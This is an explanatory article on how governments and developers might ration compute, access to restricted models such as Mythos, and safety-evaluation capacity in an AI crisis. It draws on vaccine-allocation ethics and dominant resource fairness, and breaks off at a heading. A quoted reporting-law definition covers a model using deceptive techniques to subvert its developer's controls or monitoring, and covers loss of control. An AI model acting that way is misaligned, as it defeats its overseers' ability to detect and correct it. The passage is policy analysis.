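# Rationing compute and AI safety testing among governments and developers in a crisis

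## What is scarce in an AI crisis, and who competes for it

Rationing in an artificial intelligence (AI) crisis means deciding who gets computing power, who may use the most capable models, and whose models the available testers examine first. In April 2026 the White House rejected a plan by the developer Anthropic to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Officials had security concerns and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to add users without limiting the government's own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

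Mythos is a restricted model, which means its developer or a government limits it to approved users because of what it can do. About 50 organisations already had access, including operators of critical infrastructure and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The dispute was therefore over both permission to use the model and the machines that run it. Governments and developers also compete for capacity to run safety evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. Model access, machines and evaluation capacity can each run short in ordinary times. A shortage becomes a crisis when waiting for more supply would cause serious harm.

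### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It is measured in accelerator-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), so a cluster of 10,000 chips supplies at most 240,000 accelerator-hours a day.

Developers spend compute on training and on inference. In training, software adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numerical parameters, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 operations of training computation. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run at that threshold takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Chips and the speeds engineers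 achieve with them vary, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Interrupting a training run mainly delays the developer, because engineers can resume it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, whereas a cut in inference affects customers within minutes. The hardware for the two uses is also only partly interchangeable. A large training run needs thousands of chips connected by fast links, while inference can run on small groups of chips in many places, so a government that took over scattered inference chips might not be able to train a large model on them.

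Over a few days, the stock of installed chips hardly changes, so one party can get more accelerator-hours only if another gets fewer. Over months, a developer can rent capacity from cloud companies or install chips that manufacturers have already made, if a building with enough electric power is ready. Anthropic, for example, had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom by the time of the Mythos dispute, but The Decoder noted that the additional capacity would take time to come online. Building new chip factories and power plants takes years.

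### Access to models

A developer can technically give a new user access to a model in minutes, but vetting the user, agreeing on terms and finding the compute to serve the requests can take days. Over months, security clearances and secure facilities become the limit on access, and legislators may change who is entitled to request it. Over a longer period, restricting access tends to become less effective, because other developers may reach similar capabilities, and one of them may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

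Access also comes in levels. A tester using the ordinary website or API sees what a customer would see, including the model's refusals. If the developer switches the safeguards off, the tester can measure the underlying capability, which is roughly what an attacker would have after defeating them. If the developer also shares internal checkpoints and data, such as training records and logs of the model's use inside the company, the tester can find out when a behaviour first appeared and whether the developer's own tests missed it. Anyone with the full weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and study its internal workings.

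Deeper access to a model allows better tests but makes leaks more damaging, since nobody can reliably recall weights once someone has copied them. It also changes who needs compute, because the developer's servers usually run the model at shallower levels of access, whereas a tester with the full weights must supply the chips. A safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would gain little from the weights of a very large model if it had no cluster to run them on.

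Under the RAISE Act, making a model available to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore let outsiders test a model before its release without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires.

### Evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity consists of people who can design and interpret tests and environments where the tests can run safely, such as isolated networks for simulated cyberattacks. It can be measured in evaluator-weeks, where one evaluator-week is one qualified team working for one week. Part of the work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm or break its rules.

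Within days, an institute can use only the teams it already employs. Within months it can hire, but the candidates often work for the developers whose models need testing, and classified work requires clearances. Training new specialists takes years. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat promoting his own bill for mandatory government reviews, argued that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He gave no count of evaluators in the remarks MeriTalk reported. Under his bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. A shortage of evaluators could therefore lead to models being released before their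 reviews are finished.

An evaluation uses all three scarce things together, so extra supply of one may be worth nothing. Suppose that an institute has access to every model it wants to test. Let *H* be its accelerator-hours and *W* its evaluator-weeks, and let each evaluation need *h* of the former and *w* of the latter. The number of evaluations it can complete is then

min(*H*/*h*, *W*/*w*).

If the institute has a million accelerator-hours and 20 evaluator-weeks, and each evaluation needs 50,000 accelerator-hours and 4 evaluator-weeks, it has enough compute for 20 evaluations but enough evaluator time for only 5. It can therefore complete min(20, 5) = 5. Doubling its compute would not raise that number, and without access it could complete none. The formula is too strict in one respect, because automated tests allow an institute to replace some human work with compute. Still, a government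 that seizes chips to speed up testing may gain little if the shortage is of evaluators or access.

Demand for evaluators can also grow much faster than supply. Representatives of six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the Trump administration met officials on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety. If the auditors recruit from the same small group of specialists as the safety institutes, each contract takes evaluators' time away from public testing.

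### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one party's use takes it away from others, as with an accelerator-hour. They call it excludable if the holder can keep others from using it, as with model weights on a secure server.

| | Holder can exclude others | Holder cannot exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Compute; evaluation capacity; access to a model through its developer's servers | None of the three in normal conditions; a shared cluster without quotas comes close |
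| Non-rival | Access through a copy of secured weights; a confidential test result | Access to an open-weight model; a published test result |

Compute and evaluation capacity are in one cell, while access to models appears in three. A model's weights do not wear out, and copying them leaves the original intact. But every request to a running model uses accelerator-hours, so access through a developer's servers is rival whenever those servers are full. The American officials' worry about compute concerned this rival part of access. Their security worry would have remained even if Anthropic had had unlimited chips.

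### Four kinds of crisis

When a new model has dangerous capabilities, as Mythos does, access to the model and evaluators' time become scarce first. Defenders want the model so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar, and testers want it before either group has it. Compute also runs short if the developer has to serve all the defenders and testers at once.

An incident with AI agents, which use a model to carry out long series of actions with software tools, mostly strains evaluation capacity. Investigators have to read logs, reconstruct what the agents did and check whether a repair works, which requires deep access. Compute may even become easier to find, since a developer that suspends a model frees the chips it ran on.

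*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case from early 2026, when Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted an agent called OpenClaw and central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. For more serious incidents, the paper suggests that a company could call on outside experts it has already vetted, and that compute providers could cut off the hardware a model would need to spread by itself. The vetted experts would amount to a reserve of evaluator-weeks, which somebody has to pay for when there is no crisis.

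An interruption of chip supply by war, an embargo or a factory accident takes effect more slowly. Installed chips keep running, so little changes in the first days. After some months, failed chips go unreplaced and planned data centres stand empty. Parties that had counted on growth then fall behind those that already owned large clusters. The shortage affects evaluators indirectly if developers keep the remaining compute for their customers.

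Emergencies that have nothing to do with AI can also suddenly increase demand for compute, for example to simulate the spread of a disease or the path of a storm. These emergencies make compute scarce but have little effect on evaluators, unless agencies rush an untested model into service. The four kinds of emergency can coincide. For example, an embargo on chips during a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would strain all three supplies.

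### Legal triggers

Only some of these crises trigger a legal reporting deadline. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

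New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule and a shorter general deadline of 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it has enough information to reasonably believe that one has, so a slow internal review has less room to delay the report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, as Zhang and colleagues report.

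The New York definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
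- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An agent that broke into several companies' networks without hurting anyone might well fall outside all four. Discovering a dangerous capability in a laboratory test would not normally count, and an interruption of chip supply does not. Where the reporting rules apply, they give a government information, but it must still find compute or testers by other means. The 15 days that California allows would use up half of the 30-day window in Gottheimer's bill.

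### The claimants

Developers both supply scarce resources and compete for them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the restricted models and control much of the compute that runs them, but they also want that compute to serve customers and train their next models. They also need evaluators, both on their own staff and, increasingly, from outside.

Safety institutes have staff and a public mandate but depend on developers for models. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads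 unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST stated under the centre's earlier name that its agreements provide for testing before and after release.

CAISSI has $10 million a year for these duties, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), published by ABC News. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Control over it was also shifting. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move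 to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the centre's findings, while others expected it to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Outsiders also cannot easily check the terms on which Washington tests models, because the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

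Cyber defence agencies want to use restricted models as tools. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect water systems, hospitals and electric grids, and the NSA already has access to Mythos. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would also review new models before release, so it would both use restricted models and recommend the terms of their deployment.

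Independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, have expertise but cannot compel developers to cooperate. They need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and often need the developer's compute too, which makes it awkward for them to publish findings the developer dislikes.

States without a leading developer have the weakest claim on restricted models, since the companies that hold them answer to another government. They may also hear of trouble late. California may pass incident reports to the federal government and its own state bodies, but foreign governments are not on its list of recipients, and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The United Kingdom, one of these states, spends roughly eight times as much on its institute as the United States spends on its own, according to the Associated Press, but most of the models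 the institute would want to test belong to American companies. It can offer evaluators' time, which Washington is short of, in return for access it cannot compel.

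## Rules for dividing a scarce resource, with a worked example

A rationing rule sets how much claimants each get, based on facts about them. Some rules use only the order in which requests arrived. Others depend on an estimate of how much harm each claimant's work would prevent, which is harder to obtain and easier to distort.

Suppose an allocator, the body that applies the rule, has 9,000 accelerator-hours and 18 evaluator-weeks to divide between a government, A, and a developer, B. Both want to run as many safety tests as possible. Each of A's tests takes 1,000 accelerator-hours and 4 evaluator-weeks, and averts 1 unit of expected harm (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability). Each of B's tests is more automated, so it takes 3,000 accelerator-hours but only 1 evaluator-week, and it averts 4 units. An unfinished test averts nothing.

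| Rule | What the allocator must know | A's tests | B's tests | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, A first | Order of arrival | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| First come, first served, B first | Order of arrival | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Lottery for first place | Who the claimants are | 2 on average | 2 on average | 10 on average |
| Official priority for governments | Each claimant's class | 4 | 1 | 8 |
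| Equal shares | Number of claimants | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Market with equal budgets | What each claimant will buy | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Dominant resource fairness | Hours and weeks per test | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Greatest reduction of harm | Hours, weeks and harm averted per test | 0 | 3 | 12 |

### Queues, lotteries and official priority

Under first come, first served, the allocator meets each request in full until supply runs out. If A arrives first, it runs 4 tests, since a fifth would bring its total to 20 evaluator-weeks and only 18 are available. That leaves 5,000 hours and 2 weeks, enough for one test by B. If B arrives first, it uses all 9,000 hours on 3 tests, and A gets nothing although 15 evaluator-weeks remain idle. The total of 12 units in that case is luck, because the allocator did not consider harm. The rule favours claimants who hear of the supply early and have staff ready to apply, and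 it encourages all claimants to ask before they know what they need.

A lottery removes the advantage of speed. If the allocator draws lots for first place, each claimant has an even chance of going first. A can expect (4 + 0)/2 = 2 tests and B (1 + 3)/2 = 2, with 10 units of harm averted on average. Lotteries need almost no information, which makes them attractive when claims are about equally strong. But they ignore differences in need, and a company could improve its odds by entering several subsidiaries.

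Under official priority, a government ranks classes of claimants and serves each class before the next. Ranking governments first produces the same division as A arriving first, while ranking developers first produces B's 3 tests. The ranking therefore determines the division, and people can disagree about both the ranking and the reasons for it. *Prioritising access to pandemic influenza vaccine* (Williams and Dawson, 2020) found that writers on the ethics of influenza vaccination often proposed different priority groups, such as health workers, the young or the old, and gave different reasons, including best overall outcomes, fairness and vulnerability.

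An official list also needs a rule for when one class needs more than the whole supply. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* turns the principles of priority and equal treatment of equals into formal conditions for dividing supplies among territories or organisations, and shows that exactly one procedure satisfies them all. Somebody still has to draw up the ranking, and claimants will lobby to be in a higher class.

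### Equal shares and dominant resource fairness

With equal shares, A and B each receive 4,500 hours and 9 weeks. A has enough compute for 4 tests but enough evaluator time for only 2. B has plenty of evaluator time but enough compute for only 1 test. Together they leave 4,000 hours and 9 weeks unused and avert 6 units, the lowest total in the table.

A trade would help both. If A gives B 1,500 hours in return for 3 evaluator-weeks, A has 3,000 hours and 12 weeks, exactly enough for 3 tests. B has 6,000 hours and 6 weeks, enough for 2. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule of that name for shared computer clusters. The rule leads to the same numbers of tests without bargaining.

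A claimant's dominant resource is the one of which it uses the largest fraction of total supply. Each of A's tests takes 1/9 of the hours and 4/18, or 2/9, of the evaluator-weeks, so A's dominant resource is evaluator time. Each of B's takes 3/9, or 1/3, of the hours and 1/18 of the weeks, so B's is compute. The allocator gives both claimants the same fraction of their dominant resources, and makes that fraction as large as supply permits. If A runs *a* tests and B runs *b*, equality requires

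2*a*/9 = *b*/3, so *b* = 2*a*/3.

Compute runs out first, when *a* + 3*b* = 9 (in thousands of hours). Substituting for *b* gives 3*a* = 9, so A runs 3 tests and B runs 2. Each gets two-thirds of the supply of its dominant resource. Together, the tests use 14 of the 18 evaluator-weeks and avert 3 + 8 = 11 units.

*Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2022) gives a general formula for the common fraction *x*:

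*x* = 1 / max over resources *r* of (the sum of *d*(*i*, *r*) over all claimants *i*).

Here *d*(*i*, *r*) is the fraction of resource *r* that claimant *i* would need if it held the whole supply of its dominant resource. For compute, A's value is 1/2 and B's is 1, which sum to 3/2. For evaluator time, the values are 1 and 1/6, which sum to 7/6. The larger sum is 3/2, so *x* = 2/3. In practice, the allocator can skip this calculation and repeatedly give one more test to whichever claimant has the smaller dominant share.

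The numbers match an example in Ghodsi and colleagues' conference slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, where two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. The slides also explain why the allocator should not add up each claimant's fractions of all resources and equalise the totals. In a cluster with 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory, that method can leave a user with 43% of both, less than the 50% it would have had from a separate cluster half the size.

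*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) defines the main properties researchers look for in such rules. A rule satisfies sharing incentive if each of *n* claimants does at least as well as it would with 1/*n* of each resource. An allocation is envy-free if no claimant would prefer another's bundle. A rule is strategy-proof if no claimant can gain by misreporting its needs. Dominant resource fairness has all three properties if claimants can use fractions of a test. In the example, neither party envies the other, because A could not finish even one test with B's 2 evaluator-weeks, and B could run only one test with A's 3,000 hours.

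The guarantee compares each claimant's result with an equal split, which may differ greatly from what the claimant owns. Suppose B brought all 9,000 hours and 3 evaluator-weeks to the pool, while A brought the other 15 weeks. B could run 3 tests alone but runs only 2 in the pool, so it has no reason to join. *Dominant Resource Fairness with Meta-Types* (2020) uses a stricter standard for pooled resources, under which each participant must do at least as well as it could with its own resources. A developer that owns most of the compute would probably insist on that standard, or on something else in return for its hours.

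New supply can also leave a member of the pool with less. If both supplies in the example are ten times larger, the rule gives A 30 tests and B 20. If the allocator then obtains four times as many accelerator-hours, evaluator time becomes scarce for both claimants, and B's allocation rises to 72 tests while A's falls to 27. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, no rule that guarantees equal-split shares and wastes nothing can always avoid such losses.

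*No justified complaints* (2011) criticises dominant resource fairness for using each user's largest share of any resource rather than their share of the resources that are scarce for the system as a whole. In the example, only compute runs out, and A gets a third of it while B gets two-thirds. A could reasonably object that B's share of compute matters more than A's share of evaluator-weeks, because some evaluator-weeks remain unused.

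### Prices and auctions

An allocator can also sell hours and weeks to the highest bidders. If A and B valued a unit of averted harm equally and had enough money, B would outbid A for compute, because 1,000 hours avert 4/3 units in B's tests and 1 unit in A's. The auction would then avert the maximum 12 units without the allocator estimating anything.

In reality, bids depend on the buyer's wealth and own benefit. Much of the harm that B's tests avert would have fallen on people who pay B nothing, so B might bid only what an earlier product launch is worth to it. A wealthy government might outbid everyone for tests of little value. *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* reports that vaccines mostly went to countries that could pay for or manufacture them. Six months after the first approval, 43% of people in high-income countries had been vaccinated, compared with 1% in low-income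 countries.

Equal budgets remove the effect of wealth. In one version, each claimant starts with an equal share of every resource and trades at market prices. If tests were divisible, 1,000 accelerator-hours in the example would cost 18 times as much as an evaluator-week. A would run about 4.1 tests and B about 1.6, or 4 and 1 in whole tests. With divisible tests, the market uses all the compute and evaluator time, whereas dominant resource fairness leaves 4 evaluator-weeks idle. The market's result is less equal, with A holding 91% of its dominant resource and B 55%.

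B can also manipulate this market. If it claims to need 2 evaluator-weeks per test, the apparent demand for evaluators raises their price, and 1,000 compute hours now cost only 6 times as much as an evaluator-week. B pays for evaluator-weeks it does not need but saves more on compute, so its allocation rises from about 1.6 tests to 1.8, while A's falls from about 4.1 to 3.6.

### Greatest reduction of harm

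To minimise harm directly, the allocator chooses the numbers of tests that maximise *a* + 4*b* within the supply of hours and weeks. The best choice is 3 tests for B and none for A, which averts 12 units. Dominant resource fairness averts one unit less but gives A 3 tests, a small loss if A's participation matters for other reasons. The loss grows if B's tests avert more harm. If each averted 40 units, minimising harm would avert 120 and dominant resource fairness only 83.

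The result is also sensitive to the estimates. B's third test uses 3,000 hours, enough for 3 tests by A, so it is worth running only if it averts more than 3 units. Repeated tests of one model may well find less each time. If B's third test averted only 2 units, the best division would be 3 tests for A and 2 for B, which is the division that dominant resource fairness produces.

Uncertainty alone does not necessarily change the decision. Suppose B's tests are equally likely to avert 1 unit each or 7 units each. The average is still 4, so an allocator that cares only about averages would still give B everything. This would avert 3 units in the bad case and 21 in the good case, whereas the 3–2 division would avert 5 and 17. An allocator that wants to avoid the worst outcomes might therefore choose the more even division.

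When an allocator funds the tests with the highest estimated value, they also tend to turn out less valuable than estimated. Some estimates are high because the test is valuable and others because somebody overestimated it, and choosing the highest estimates selects a disproportionate share of the overestimates. The allocator can reduce the problem by funding one test at a time and revising its estimates after each result, if the emergency allows for the delay.

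### Why claimants exaggerate

A claimant that gains from looking needier has a reason to overstate its needs, even if it expects its rivals to be honest. Under the harm-reduction rule, A gets nothing if it reports its true figure of 1 unit per test. If it reports 1.4 units, the 3–2 division appears to avert 4.2 + 8 = 12.2 units, slightly more than the 12 from B's 3 tests alone. A gains 3 tests by overstating its figure by 40%, and the harm actually averted drops from 12 units to 11. B could respond by raising its own estimate, and A could then raise its figure again. After a few rounds, the allocator could learn very little from the figures.

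Ghodsi and colleagues describe similar behaviour in ordinary data centres. One cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of processing slot, and users who found one quota too low ran that work in slots meant for the other. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so some users ran programs that only occupied the processors. When a scheduler tries to keep machines as full as possible, a user can also obtain more by inflating its request until it fills the cluster neatly.

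Exaggerating need does not help a claimant under equal shares, because the allocator never asks about need. Dominant resource fairness relies on reported needs, but misreporting them does not help either. If B claims that each test takes 6,000 hours, it still gets two-thirds of the compute but only 1 evaluator-week instead of 2, so it completes one test instead of two. If A claims 2,000 hours per test, its evaluator time falls from 12 weeks to 9, enough for two tests instead of three. The allocator can also detect such lies more easily by measuring what claimants use.

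This protection covers only the quantities that each test needs. A claimant might also lie about which versions of a resource it can use, for example by saying that its tests work only on the newest chips or with evaluators who hold security clearances. *Dominant Resource Fairness with Meta-Types* therefore counts such lies as manipulation too. An organisation can also get around the ordinary rule by splitting in two. In the example with ten times the supply, B could raise its total from 20 tests to 24 by registering as two developers, while A's total would fall from 30 to 18.

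Under first come, first served or official priority, nobody checks claims of need unless the allocator adds a separate review. Auctions make exaggeration expensive, but large buyers can still influence prices. The harm-reduction rule is the most vulnerable to misleading claims, which are hard to check in AI testing because the developer often knows the most about its model's dangers. An allocator can ask an independent body to produce all the estimates, but that body would need access to the models and would use up some of the scarce evaluator time.

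### The ethics of sharing vaccines between countries

*An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Fair Priority Model for deciding who should have priority for COVID-19 vaccines worldwide. The model rests on three values: limiting harm and benefiting people, giving priority to the disadvantaged, and treating everyone with equal moral concern.

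The model has three phases. The first gives priority to countries where a dose would save the most years of life. It uses one standard life table, so a death at a given age counts as the same loss everywhere, and early deaths, which are more common in poor countries, count for more. The second phase also considers how much each dose would reduce poverty and prevent the loss of national income. The third gives priority to countries with higher transmission rates, until every country has enough vaccine to stop the spread. Emanuel and colleagues suggested moving to the second phase once the worldwide burden of COVID-19 had fallen to about that of influenza.

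The Fair Priority Model is a form of harm reduction that gives extra weight to the worst-off. Applied to A and B, it would begin with 3 tests for B. If A's tests protected much poorer people, the allocator might count each unit of harm they averted as more than one. A weight between 4/3 and 4 would change the split to 3 tests for A and 2 for B, and a weight above 4 would change it to 4 and 1.

*Combatting Covid-19* calls the model unethically selective because it treats some deaths as worse than others. A practical objection is stronger because it applies even to people who accept the model's values. Sharma, Kawa and Gomber, in *WHO's allocation framework for COVAX*, agree that allocation by need is better in theory, but conclude that equal shares would probably avert more deaths given political realities.

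COVAX was the international facility for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines. Under the World Health Organization's plan (WHO, 2020), every participating country would first receive doses for 3% of its population, then more until it had enough for 20%. Only after that, countries at higher risk would receive doses faster. WHO argued that fixed shares would give countries certainty and encourage more of them to join. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* thought the 20% share had helped persuade countries to join, including some that paid for their own doses. But joining did not guarantee a large supply, as the allocations approved through COVAX came to less than 10% of the roughly 8 billion doses given worldwide, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*.

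Dividing a resource by population ignores differences in need between countries. Emanuel and colleagues point out that two countries of the same size can suffer very different numbers of early deaths, and that nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population regardless of how many people had HIV. This objection is serious when reliable data on need exist. When they don't, population is useful because it is easy to check. WHO left death rates out of its later, risk-based phase, partly because countries reported them inconsistently.

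Governments also claim a right to protect their own people first. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), the philosopher Cécile Fabre describes one version of this argument, that people who live under the same state owe one another some priority, whatever their ethnicity. Emanuel and colleagues accept some national priority, but they argue that once a country can keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average, it should release further vaccine doses to countries that cannot. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) sets the limit by deaths instead, allowing a government to keep the doses it needs to bring mortality down to the level of a bad influenza season, as long as it also takes reasonable public health measures.

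Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021), in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*, reject even limited national priority. They argue that fairness concerns individuals rather than countries, and that most people have little choice about where they live. Fredette (2025), in *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice*, adds that rich countries helped cause the poverty and environmental damage that make pandemics worse elsewhere. He adapts Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond to argue that someone who made the pond deeper owes the child more than a bystander does.

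*Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine* defends limited priority by arguing that a scheme must be workable and must begin from each state's responsibility for the health of its own population. This explains why governments will keep some doses, but it does not fully answer Herlitz and colleagues, who object to the moral claim. The case for an upper limit is stronger because it holds even for governments that insist on some national priority.

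### Where AI testing resembles vaccination

Vaccine doses and AI safety tests are both more valuable when they arrive early, and both can protect people outside the country that receives them. They also depend on other scarce inputs. Herlitz and colleagues noted that one vaccine needed storage at −70°C, while only 28% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had reliable electricity. Extra accelerator-hours would likewise be of little use without evaluators.

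The ethical case for helping the worst-off also partly applies here. A country without its own developer or safety institute may be unable to protect itself from a dangerous model built elsewhere. Fredette's argument may apply more directly to this case than to vaccines, because it is easier to establish who built a model than to trace how one country's past actions worsened a pandemic for another.

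A dose mainly protects the person who receives it, whereas one good test can protect everyone exposed to the model. If the tester shares its result, other countries can avoid repeating the work. The order in which evaluators test the models may then matter more than which country controls the test.

Vaccine planners also had life tables and standard measures of disease. Nobody has a comparable record of deaths or losses from advanced AI, so an allocator would have to rely on judgements about rare events, often using information from the developer. There is also no threshold, like the transmission or influenza threshold for vaccines, to show when a country has tested enough and should release its evaluators to others.

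Population shares make little sense for developers, which have no population. They could guide a division among governments, but a small country might host the model that most urgently needs testing, while a large one hosts none.

Emanuel and colleagues argued that vaccine allocation should not penalise countries for a poor response to the pandemic, because individuals had little influence over their governments. The same reasoning applies to the public exposed to a badly tested model, but not to the company that built it. If a careless developer could always obtain emergency evaluators at public expense, it would have less reason to pay for its own. An allocator could give such a model priority and charge the developer for the testing.

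The incentives to exaggerate also differ, so an allocator has less reason to trust claims about AI risk than the vaccine planners had to trust reports of disease. Emanuel and colleagues expected countries to resist overstating their outbreaks, because they needed to reassure citizens, visitors and investors. A developer that describes its model as dangerous may likewise frighten customers or attract regulation, but it may also impress investors with the model's abilities. A government may exaggerate a foreign model's dangers to justify restricting it.

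## Reserving and redirecting compute within a country

The United States has already redirected compute in one national emergency. In March 2020, government agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on powerful computers. Owners decided how much to donate, so the consortium did not have to compel anyone. A government that needs more compute than owners will donate has to keep capacity in reserve, pay in advance for the right to interrupt other users, or compel suppliers to serve it first.

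### The COVID-19 computing consortium

Members first offered time on their machines. Researchers then submitted proposals through a common portal, reviewers assessed them, and the consortium matched each approved project with a suitable machine. Finally, staff gave the researchers access and helped them start work. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy, reports in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) that the consortium set up its basic procedures within a week, partly by using the National Science Foundation's existing tools for reviewing proposals.

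By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members from many countries and over 600 petaflops of combined computing power (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). Reviewers had examined over 180 proposals, and over 100 projects were running or finished. Researchers used the machines to study the virus's structure and spread, look for drugs and vaccines, and plan deliveries of medical supplies. The consortium did all this "without exchange of money or contracts", IBM's research director, Dario Gil, said in remarks reported by Route Fifty. More than half of the proposals led to projects, which suggests the shortage was fairly mild.

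The consortium was small by AI standards. At 600 petaflops, it would have needed more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in New York's RAISE Act. A developer with 100,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier has about 67 times as much capacity. The comparison is rough, because supercomputer ratings usually refer to more precise arithmetic than AI training needs. Still, a similar consortium would probably need AI developers or large cloud companies as members to help much with work on the largest models.

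The members took the donated machines from other scientists, whose research had to wait, and staff had to run the consortium on top of their usual work. The council worried that diverting people and machines could harm long-term competitiveness. It also concluded that the consortium had involved health and emergency agencies too late, which limited its contribution to patient care.

Working without contracts let the consortium start quickly but restricted what it could support. Without formal agreements on intellectual property, it supported only open research that its users could publish. University groups did most of this research, and small companies did some. The consortium excluded confidential drug development and operational work such as cyber defence and protecting infrastructure. The same limits would have ruled out tests of a restricted AI model, because the testers would handle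 secret information about the model and might discover new ways to attack computer systems.

### The plan for a national reserve

In the same 2021 document, the council proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve for any national emergency. It compared the reserve with the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of civilian aircraft that the US military can call on in a crisis. Agencies, universities and companies would sign agreements before an emergency to contribute software, data and experts as well as machines.

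A programme office would write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve in the crises it could foresee. The office would begin the approval process when an event met the criteria, and could also request activation for an unforeseen event. A separate federal body would approve the policies for activation and allocation, so the people running the reserve would not set their own rules. The office would hold at least one exercise a year.

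Applicants would explain how ready they were, how much their work might help, which machines they needed and how they would publish the results. Allocating compute by estimated benefit in this way would give applicants a reason to exaggerate. The council also expected users to release their data and code publicly, although it wanted the reserve to support sensitive work that the consortium had excluded. A team testing a restricted model's ability to attack hospitals could not safely publish everything it used and found, so a reserve for AI crises would need an exception.

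The council estimated that the programme office would cost $2 million a year, and a software platform linking the machines another $2 million. Computing capacity would cost far more. Based on agencies' experience with similar schemes, the council estimated that the reserve would need 20% extra capacity in normal times, adding 20% to an agency's annual investment in computing resources. An agency that invests $500 million a year would spend another $100 million. The council gave no calculation for the 20% figure, so it is best read as a planning assumption.

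Under one option in the plan, an agency would receive extra machines to use for its own work between emergencies, and in return would hand over a much larger part of its system during a crisis. Suppose an agency with 100 machines receives 20 more and promises 60 in an emergency. It would have 120 machines in normal times but only 60 for its own users in a crisis, 40 fewer than it started with. Paying for the extra capacity makes interruptions more acceptable, but users would still face them.

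The reserve could also fail when people needed it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven respondents to a public consultation on the plan, warned that an emergency might disrupt the reserve's own machines. A cyberattack on cloud companies, for example, could do this.

### The exercise of August 2024

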